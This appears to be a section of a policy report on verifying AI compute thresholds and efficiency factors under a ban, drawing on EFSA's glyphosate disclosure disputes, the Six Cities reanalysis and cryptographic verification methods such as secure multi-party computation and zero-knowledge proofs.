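On 27 November 2015, Christopher Portier and 95 other scientists wrote to the EU's health commissioner to criticise EFSA's conclusion. Portier had attended IARC's meeting as an invited specialist. IARC gives this role to experts with a real or apparent conflict of interest, and they are not allowed to take part in the evaluation. Portier has disclosed that he advised a US law firm involved in glyphosate litigation.

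The letter's signatories urged the Commission to disregard EFSA's finding. FoodIngredientsFirst's *EFSA defends conclusion to its assessment of glyphosate safety* quotes their complaint that Germany had not reached its decision "in an open and transparent manner". The signatories also argued that other scientists could not review a conclusion that relied on unpublished evidence. EFSA's director, Bernhard Url, rejected the criticism in January 2016, as The Western Producer's *EU food safety watchdog hits back at scientists in glyphosate row* reported.

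In its detailed reply, EFSA pointed out that its published summaries were at least as detailed as the government reports IARC had used. This was a fair answer, since IARC had also relied on summaries of unpublished studies. But EFSA also said the studies themselves were public, which was at best partly true. When four members of the European Parliament asked for them that March, EFSA identified 182 relevant studies and acknowledged that 82 were unpublished, a number it later corrected to 75.

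In December 2016 EFSA released the raw data and tables of findings from those 75 studies. It withheld the methods and discussion sections because the companies had invested heavily in the studies and publication might harm them commercially. It also argued that outsiders could check its work using the data alone. I doubt that, because readers need to know how a laboratory ran an experiment before they can judge its tumour counts. Similarly, they need to know what a developer counted as training compute before they can judge the total it reports.

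The four members sued over the 12 rat and mouse studies they considered most important. On 7 March 2019 the EU General Court ruled in their favour. EU law presumes an overriding public interest in information that "relates to emissions into the environment", and a company's commercial interests cannot outweigh it. EFSA argued that laboratory tests at unrealistic doses did not relate to emissions. The court disagreed, because farmers release glyphosate into the environment whenever they use it and the studies were meant to establish how it affects people.

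The court ruled the same way that day in a case about two toxicity studies used to set glyphosate's acceptable daily intake, according to a court press release that the European Ombudsman (2019) republished in part.

These rulings would probably do little to help someone obtain an AI developer's scaling curves. The court did not weigh the value of outside scrutiny against the harm to the companies, because the law already gave disclosure priority for information about emissions. Training compute is not an emission, so a court would probably have to weigh the two interests, and the developer might win.

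The case was also slow. EFSA did not appeal, and Greens/EFA's *EU safety authority decides not to appeal landmark transparency judgement* (2019) gave 24 May as the deadline for handing over the studies, more than three years after the request. The EU had already renewed glyphosate's approval in December 2017. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall more than thirtyfold during a dispute that long.

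### Publication with listed exceptions

The EU has since made publication the norm. A citizens' initiative to ban glyphosate had drawn attention to concerns about industry studies, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1381* (2019) cites it as evidence that the rules needed to change. For applications submitted since 27 March 2021, EFSA must publish the supporting studies as soon as it accepts an application as valid. A company may ask to keep only certain information confidential:

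| Information | When the exception does not apply |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing process, including innovative methods | If relevant to safety |
| Commercial links between the applicant and producers or importers | |
| Sourcing, market shares and business strategy | |
| Quantities of each component | If relevant to safety |
| Impurities in a pesticide's active substance | If relevant to health or the environment |
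| Test results from production batches of the active substance | |
| Complete composition of a pesticide product | |

The last three rows are extra exceptions for pesticides. Even for information on the list, the company must show that publication could significantly harm its interests. EFSA may still publish the information in an emergency, and it must publish anything that forms part of its conclusions about foreseeable effects on health or the environment.

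The company submits a full version and a public version with the confidential parts removed, and explains each removal. EFSA publishes the public version immediately and then judges each confidentiality request, though for a substance's first approval the member state handling the application does this. If EFSA intends to reject a request, the company has two weeks to object or withdraw its application. EFSA must decide within ten weeks of receiving the request. The company then has two weeks to ask EFSA to reconsider, and EFSA has three more to answer. After another two weeks, EFSA can publish the disputed information unless the company goes to court and wins a suspension.

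That adds up to about 17 weeks, but EFSA's reviewers can keep working during that time because they have the full version throughout. The process would suit a yearly compute review better than the IPCC's access rule, under which a developer would have to show a document to any reviewer who asks or keep it out of the assessment. EFSA's process also requires the company to justify secrecy. By contrast, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment without having to show that publication would cause harm.

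The list of exceptions would need rewriting for AI. A reader can check whether glyphosate gave rats tumours without learning how a factory makes it, but evidence about training efficiency is much harder to separate from trade secrets. The nearest equivalent of a manufacturing process is a developer's training algorithm, and the exception for processes does not cover information relevant to safety. In a review of efficiency, that wording could force a developer to publish the algorithm. A compute review could instead publish training totals and scaling curves but let developers withhold the details of their algorithms.

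Pesticide makers also have a protection that AI developers would lack. EU rules restrict companies from using a rival's published studies to get their own products approved, and anyone who downloads the studies must agree to respect those limits. This protects the money the rival spent on testing. An AI developer would worry more that its rivals could learn how to train better models, and it would be hard to prove that they had.

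The regulation's register of studies may be its most useful part for a compute review. Companies must tell EFSA about each study they commission for an application, including its scope, the laboratory and the planned dates. If they leave out a registered study without a good reason, the application is invalid, and the assessment starts six months after they resubmit it with the study. This makes it harder to run several studies and submit only the reassuring ones.

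A compute review could require developers to register scaling experiments in the same way, so that they could not show reviewers only the curves with slow gains. But AI developers run many more experiments than pesticide makers do, so the requirement might have to cover only the larger ones. Reviewers would also need some power over developers that did not comply. EFSA has this power because it can refuse to consider an application, and a pesticide maker cannot sell its product in the EU without approval.

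In serious controversies, the Commission can ask EFSA to order publicly funded studies to verify the evidence. Repeating a large training run would be very expensive, so a compute review might instead have an outside institute reanalyse the developer's data.

### After the studies came out

The scientific dispute continued after EFSA released the raw data. Five months later, Portier (2017) wrote that he still had serious concerns about the scientific quality of the EU's evaluations. By then the European Chemicals Agency had also found no grounds for classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen.

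The EU then reassessed glyphosate. In 2022 its chemicals agency again found no grounds for classifying it as a carcinogen, and in July 2023 EFSA reported that it had identified no critical areas of concern. That November the Commission renewed the approval until December 2033, after member states failed to reach the required majority for or against.

The new transparency rules did not apply to this renewal. The previous approval ran until December 2022, and manufacturers had to apply at least three years before it expired, well before March 2021. The reassessment therefore provides little evidence of how well the rules work, although critics had been able to obtain the 12 disputed studies since 2019.

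There is also little sign that disclosure won over EFSA's critics. In a 2023 letter, PAN Europe, which campaigns against pesticides, complained that EFSA had not answered its legal and scientific arguments and warned that this would increase distrust. Access to more studies would not have resolved that complaint. But one campaign group's letter is weak evidence about the wider public, and distrust might have been worse if the studies had stayed secret.

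## How a threshold review could combine open and confidential evidence

A new body could borrow from most of these reviews, though none is a complete model for compute thresholds. The reviews differ most in what happened to a company or country that withheld its evidence.

| Review | Who saw the confidential evidence | Who else could check it | What came out | Cost of withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
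| IPCC | Authors and any reviewer who asked | Investigators of alleged errors | Reports, drafts and comments | Authors could not use the evidence |
| Fluorocarbon survey | The accountants | Scientists, indirectly, by measuring the air | Industry totals | None |
| Kyoto inventories | A few cleared reviewers | Later review teams, if the country agreed | Merged figures and findings | A cautious estimate could replace the country's own |
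| EU pesticides since 2021 | EFSA and national experts | Anyone, for most of each study | Studies without the listed secrets | An invalid application |
| EU AI Act | The Commission and its experts | Nobody outside | Covered models and any new threshold | Fines |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's staff | Nobody outside | Conclusions and a list of redactions | None |

Kyoto reviewers could penalise countries for secrecy because those countries needed room under an emissions limit, and pesticide reviewers could penalise companies because they needed approval to sell a product. Under a ban, AI developers would need permission to train close to the limit, and governments could grant it only to those that shared evidence. Without that condition, the review would rely on goodwill, as METR's did.

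### Publishing the evidence later

Old scaling curves are less sensitive than new ones. If efficiency improves ninefold a year, a two-year-old algorithm needs 81 times as much compute as the latest one to reach the same capability, so leading rivals would learn little from its curve. A slower developer, or somebody trying to train a banned model on a small hidden cluster, might learn more. The body should therefore publish curves and compute totals but not the training methods behind them.

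Outsiders might find a mistake too late, as with the IPCC's glacier error, so delayed publication can't replace checks before the decision. It would mainly discourage careless reviewing and doctored data, because reviewers and developers would know that outsiders would later see the curves.

Before it collects anything, the body should set how long it will wait to release the curves. If release depended on the developer's consent, as it does for countries' confidential files under the UNFCCC, the curves might never be published.

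### Totals and the small-numbers problem

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) recommends that governments set up confidential reporting systems, possibly with industry-wide totals. It identifies how companies divide their compute among activities as a promising candidate for such reporting. A trusted intermediary could collect these figures, much as accountants did for the fluorocarbon makers.

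If a review publishes a total for only two developers, each can subtract its own figure to find the other's, as two fluorocarbon makers could. For example, if the developers' largest runs add up to 22 × 10^24 FLOP, the one that used 8 × 10^24 knows that the other used 14 × 10^24.

Now suppose four developers have runs of 3, 5, 8 and 14 × 10^24 FLOP, so the disclosed total is 30 × 10^24. The smallest developer can subtract its own 3 and learn that the other three add up to 27, but not how much each used. If public estimates put two of them near 5 and 8, it can infer that the last used about 14. A cloud company that supplied three of the developers could calculate the fourth's figure exactly. The largest developer's figure would also be revealed if it dropped out the next year and the others' figures stayed the same, because the total would fall from 30 to 16.

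Baccarini, Blanton and Zou (2022), in *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output*, measured this kind of leak for average salaries. Besides the attacker and the target, they needed at least five participants to keep the loss of uncertainty about the target's salary below 5%, and 24 to keep it below 1%. The loss in their experiments was always less than one bit, roughly what an attacker would gain by halving the range of possible salaries.

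The salary study may understate the risk for AI developers, even though its results look tolerable for a group of four. Its attacker knew only how salaries are distributed in general, whereas an AI company knows far more about each of its rivals. Baccarini and colleagues also found that repeated averages reveal least when half the participants change between rounds, which is hardly possible when the same few companies lead every year.

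A total also fails to show how efficient the best developer is. An intermediary would be more useful for background figures, such as the share of the industry's compute that goes to reinforcement learning.

### What cryptography could add

Secure multi-party computation produces a total without requiring an accountant to see the individual figures. The Boston Women's Workforce Council uses it to study pay. According to the council's *Gender and Racial Wage Gaps in Boston by the Numbers*, its first report, in 2016, covered 69 employers, and its 2021 report covered 134. Boston University's *The Boston Women's Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline* (2023) explains that the software splits each employer's data into pieces and masks them with random numbers.

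A simple version for AI developers uses three computers with different owners. The developer whose figure is 14 picks two random numbers, say 52 and −31, and works out the third piece, −7, that brings the sum back to 14. It sends one piece to each computer. Each computer adds up the pieces it receives from all four developers and announces only its own sum. The three sums add up to 30, although no computer has seen anyone's figure. (Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which a single piece reveals nothing at all.)

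Since the published total is the same as before, rivals can still subtract their own figures from it. The method also doesn't check the figures developers enter. If the largest developer enters 9 instead of 14, the total comes out as 25 and nobody notices.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a specified calculation gives a stated result while keeping the inputs confidential. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe how this works for AI. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of its model or data that prevents it from swapping them later. It then runs a program that generates the proof, which anyone can check in seconds or less.

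One such proof shows that a committed model reaches a stated score on text chosen by an auditor. Generating the proof took about two minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters and a passage of 512 tokens. Reviewers could use proofs like this to confirm the performance figures on a scaling curve without seeing the model.

The compute figures are harder to prove, because the developer would have to prove the training itself. Xia and colleagues report that proving a single step of a low-compute form of fine-tuning takes about a thousand times as long as running the step. At that ratio, a 90-day training run would take nearly 250 years to prove on the same hardware.

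Proving facts about a finished model's answers is starting to take less computation. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that proves a response came from a particular committed model. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times the normal computation. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify rules on the pace of AI development. In a threshold review, they could show that the model reviewers tested was the one the developer had declared. However, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warned that the leading kind of zero-knowledge proof did not hide a model's architecture, which a developer may want to keep secret.

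Inspectors can check training compute by repeating a sample of the work, which takes much less compute than repeating the whole run. A developer can save snapshots of a model during training, and inspectors can rerun the stretch between two of them to see whether they get the same result. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal to run these checks on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. Rerunning 1% of a 10^25 FLOP run would take 100 H100 chips about a month at 35% utilisation.

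None of these methods shows that the developer chose the right inputs. A developer that wanted to hide a ninefold gain could train a model with an algorithm that gave only a fourfold gain, then give a valid proof of that model's performance. The commitments may be more useful than the proofs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system in which a developer commits to its data and model before answering auditors' questions. If developers had to fingerprint their experiment records every month, they could not rewrite them after learning what the reviewers were looking for. This would serve a similar purpose to EFSA's register of studies and take little effort.

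### Reanalysis and the Six Cities study

In 1993 researchers at Harvard published a study of 8,111 adults in six American cities. Death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. Four years later the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used the result to support new limits on fine particles in the air. Industry representatives and members of Congress wanted other analysts to see the data, but Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality.

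Harvard asked the Health Effects Institute to recheck the study. The institute typically gets half its money from the EPA and half from makers of vehicles and engines. It chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa from 13 applicants, after considering their ties to the original researchers and to campaigns over the new limits. The team had to keep the data in a secure computing facility and return or dispose of its copies at the end, but it could publish its methods and results in full. It also rechecked a larger study by the American Cancer Society. The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) reports these ratios:

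| Study | Adults followed | Original mortality ratio | Reanalysed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard Six Cities | 8,111 | 1.26 | 1.28 |
| American Cancer Society | 552,138 | 1.17 | 1.18 |

The team found a few coding errors, which made little difference. It then tried other statistical models. The link between fine particles and deaths remained, but it was weaker in some models, such as those that accounted for sulphur dioxide. A compute review would need both steps. Analysts would recalculate a developer's efficiency factor from its raw records, then test how much the factor changed with the choice of starting model or scale.

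The project took more than three years, which is too long for a yearly limit. But the participants spent almost a year of that choosing the team and agreeing on access to the data. A permanent body could settle both in advance and recheck one randomly chosen developer each year.

The reanalysis did not end the political argument. Scott Pruitt, who led the EPA in 2017 and 2018, revived the complaint about secret science, according to Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates*. By then Harvard researchers had reached the same main conclusion using Medicare records, which others could obtain much more easily. A compute review could likewise repeat whatever analyses it can on open-weight models, so that part of its case does not depend on confidential data.

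Returning the data was enough to protect the participants in the Six Cities study. It would protect an AI developer less, because analysts would still remember what they learned from a scaling curve after returning it.

### Who gains from a wrong factor

Understating efficiency gains leaves the limit higher for everyone. If the limit starts at 10^25 FLOP, an estimated efficiency gain of 4 times per year lowers it to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP after a year, while an estimate of 9 times lowers it to 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer that plans a large run, or a government that wants its companies to catch up, would prefer the lower estimate.

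Overstating the gains lowers the limit, which can benefit an efficient developer. Suppose its next model needs 8 × 10^23 FLOP and a rival needs 2 × 10^24 to build something equally good. Any factor between 5 and 12.5 would put the limit between those two figures, stopping the rival but not the efficient developer. A company that had finished a powerful model before the ban would also gain, if the rules let it keep selling that model. Governments that want AI to slow down might prefer a high factor too.

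An overstated factor is easier to expose than an understated one. Reviewers can ask a developer that claims a factor of 9 to train a model to last year's standard with a ninth of the compute, or 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. That would take 10,000 H100s less than four days at 35% utilisation. Reviewers can't test for an understated factor this way, because a developer can't demonstrate that it has no better algorithm. Audits should therefore concentrate on low claimed factors.

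Auditors could compare a low figure with the register of experiments, interviews with the engineers, and what the company tells its investors. They could also test the company's released models. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can help a model as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute. A developer could hide a large gain by testing its old model after those improvements and its new model before them, so reviewers should test both models in finished form.

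The ban itself provides a partial cross-check. A developer could make a new algorithm look inefficient by exaggerating how much compute its model took. But the developer also has to show that the model stayed below the limit, so it can't exaggerate very far without admitting a violation. Chip suppliers' records would further limit how much it could exaggerate.

### A revision from start to finish

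Suppose a ban applies above 10^25 FLOP, and governments want the threshold to keep matching the capability that developers could reach with that much compute last year. Suppose also that four developers, A to D, each needed about 10^25 FLOP to reach that capability then. If they had needed different amounts, reviewers would have to compare the compute that each needs now, because a developer with a high factor might only be catching up.

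Before collecting any data, the body publishes its definition of the factor, its counting rules and a short list of factors it may adopt: 2, 3, 5, 7, 10, 15 and 20. It will take the highest factor it can verify and round it up to the next number on the list. If a developer refuses to share its evidence, the body will assign that developer the number after that. Governments agree to these rules before anyone knows who will be disadvantaged by them.

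A reports a factor of 4, B reports 7 and C reports 9. D refuses, citing trade secrets.

The cleared reviewers have no financial ties to any of the developers, and they read the curves and training records on company premises. According to A's records, its old algorithms needed 8 × 10^24 FLOP and its new ones need 2 × 10^24, which gives the reported factor of 4. But A left 2 × 10^24 FLOP of synthetic data generation out of the old total. Adding it brings the old total to 10^25 and the factor to 5. B's figure agrees with its chip supplier's records. The reviewers ask C for a demonstration because it has the highest factor. C then trains a model to last year's standard on a neutral cluster, using about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

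The highest verified factor is 9, which rounds up to 10, so the new limit is 10^24 FLOP. D's default factor is 15, so its own limit is 6.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

Rounding makes the common limit about 10% stricter than C's figure requires, but it keeps the exact figure confidential. Anyone can divide the old limit by the new one, so an unrounded limit would reveal C's factor of 9. With rounding, outsiders learn only that the best verified factor was above 7 and no more than 10.

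Averaging the corrected factors would have protected C better but weakened the ban. The average is 7, which gives a limit of 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Under that limit, C could build a model that would have taken 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP a year earlier.

**What everyone else receives.** Open reviewers and all member governments get the same draft at the same time.

| Group | What it receives | What it can check |
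|---|---|---|
| Cleared reviewers | Curves, training records and supplier data for A, B and C | Each factor |
| Open reviewers and governments | The definition, the checks, the range from 7 to 10, the unnamed correction, D's refusal and tests on open-weight models | The method and the step from the range to the limit |
| The public, at publication | The final report, with reviewers' comments and replies | The same |
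| The public, two years later | The curves of A, B and C | Most of the individual factors |

The draft also has to state how much the result depends on confidential evidence. METR could say that its findings relied on redacted material, but a threshold review can quantify that reliance. Here the published estimates support any factor from 3 to 10, which puts the limit between 10^24 and 3.3 × 10^24. The confidential evidence rules out most of that range. A government that distrusts the cleared reviewers can use the published range to see how far off the limit could be if they are wrong.

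Governments may then still adopt 7 to spare their companies, but they will know from the report what C could build under that limit.

If D's true factor is 6, it would gain from sharing its data, because it would then get the common limit of 10^24, 1.5 times its limit under the default. The default applies only to D because, if it lowered the limit for everyone, an efficient developer could hurt its rivals by refusing to share data.

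The default works badly if D is far ahead. With a true factor of 20 and a limit of 6.7 × 10^23 FLOP, D could build a model that would have taken 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP a year earlier, which is more than the ban was supposed to allow. Disclosing that factor would lower its limit to 5 × 10^23, so D would benefit from staying silent, as could a country whose true emissions were well above the Kyoto reviewers' cautious estimate. The body could move D up another step for each year of refusal, but it would need the power to inspect to deal with a determined outlier.

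The review's speed would still be a problem. If it took 12 weeks and C's algorithms kept improving at the same pace, they would improve by a further factor of about 1.7 before it ended. Governments could allow for this by basing the limit on the progress expected by the date it takes effect. The next review should again measure from the original level of capability, so that an error this year doesn't carry over into later limits.

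### Objections

If reviewers are split into two classes, most experts must trust a few, and Cotra objects to that kind of reliance. She also notes that companies seldom make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. An efficiency factor with a published definition comes much closer to such a claim. Open reviewers could debate the definition, which requires most of the judgement, and leave the cleared reviewers a narrower task. The open reviewers would still have to trust that the cleared reviewers had done it properly. Rotating the cleared reviewers and rechecking one developer a year would help, but outsiders still would not see the evidence.

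Giving states equal access is harder. Every government could nominate cleared reviewers, and the body could draw each team by lot. But the United States might not let a Chinese nominee read an American developer's curves, and China might likewise refuse American nominees. A jointly trusted cluster could partly solve this, since reviewers from both countries could agree on a test, run it there and see only the result. They would have to trust the hardware, and the result would be less informative than the curves. If this also failed, the governments left out might reasonably refuse to accept the limit.

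Developers could also capture the reviewers, especially those who hope to work for them. Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold shares in the company, and METR promises to disclose any conflicts of interest it can't remove. These rules are sensible, but Anthropic still decides whom to invite. The Health Effects Institute is a better model, because its own expert panel chose the analysts and excluded the researchers under review from the team. Although half its money typically came from the motor industry, it upheld two studies that supported tighter limits on air pollution. One case doesn't prove that pooled funding prevents capture, but a levy on all developers, paid to a body that picks its own reviewers, looks safer than having each developer invite its own.

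The review could also spread efficient training methods. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the four companies in its Frontier Risk Report trusted METR with access to their most capable internal models, but a body that held all their scaling curves would attract thieves. *Update on Security at METR* (2026) reports that attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models in March and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data in May. METR believes they got no sensitive information. A threshold body could lower the risk by leaving the data with the developers and asking for curves and totals before it asks how an algorithm works. It could also bar reviewers from joining a rival for a year or two, after which much of what they knew would be out of date.

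Some information would spread even if the evidence stayed confidential. When the limit falls tenfold, every developer learns that somebody has found an efficiency gain of more than sevenfold, and the less efficient developers will start looking for it.
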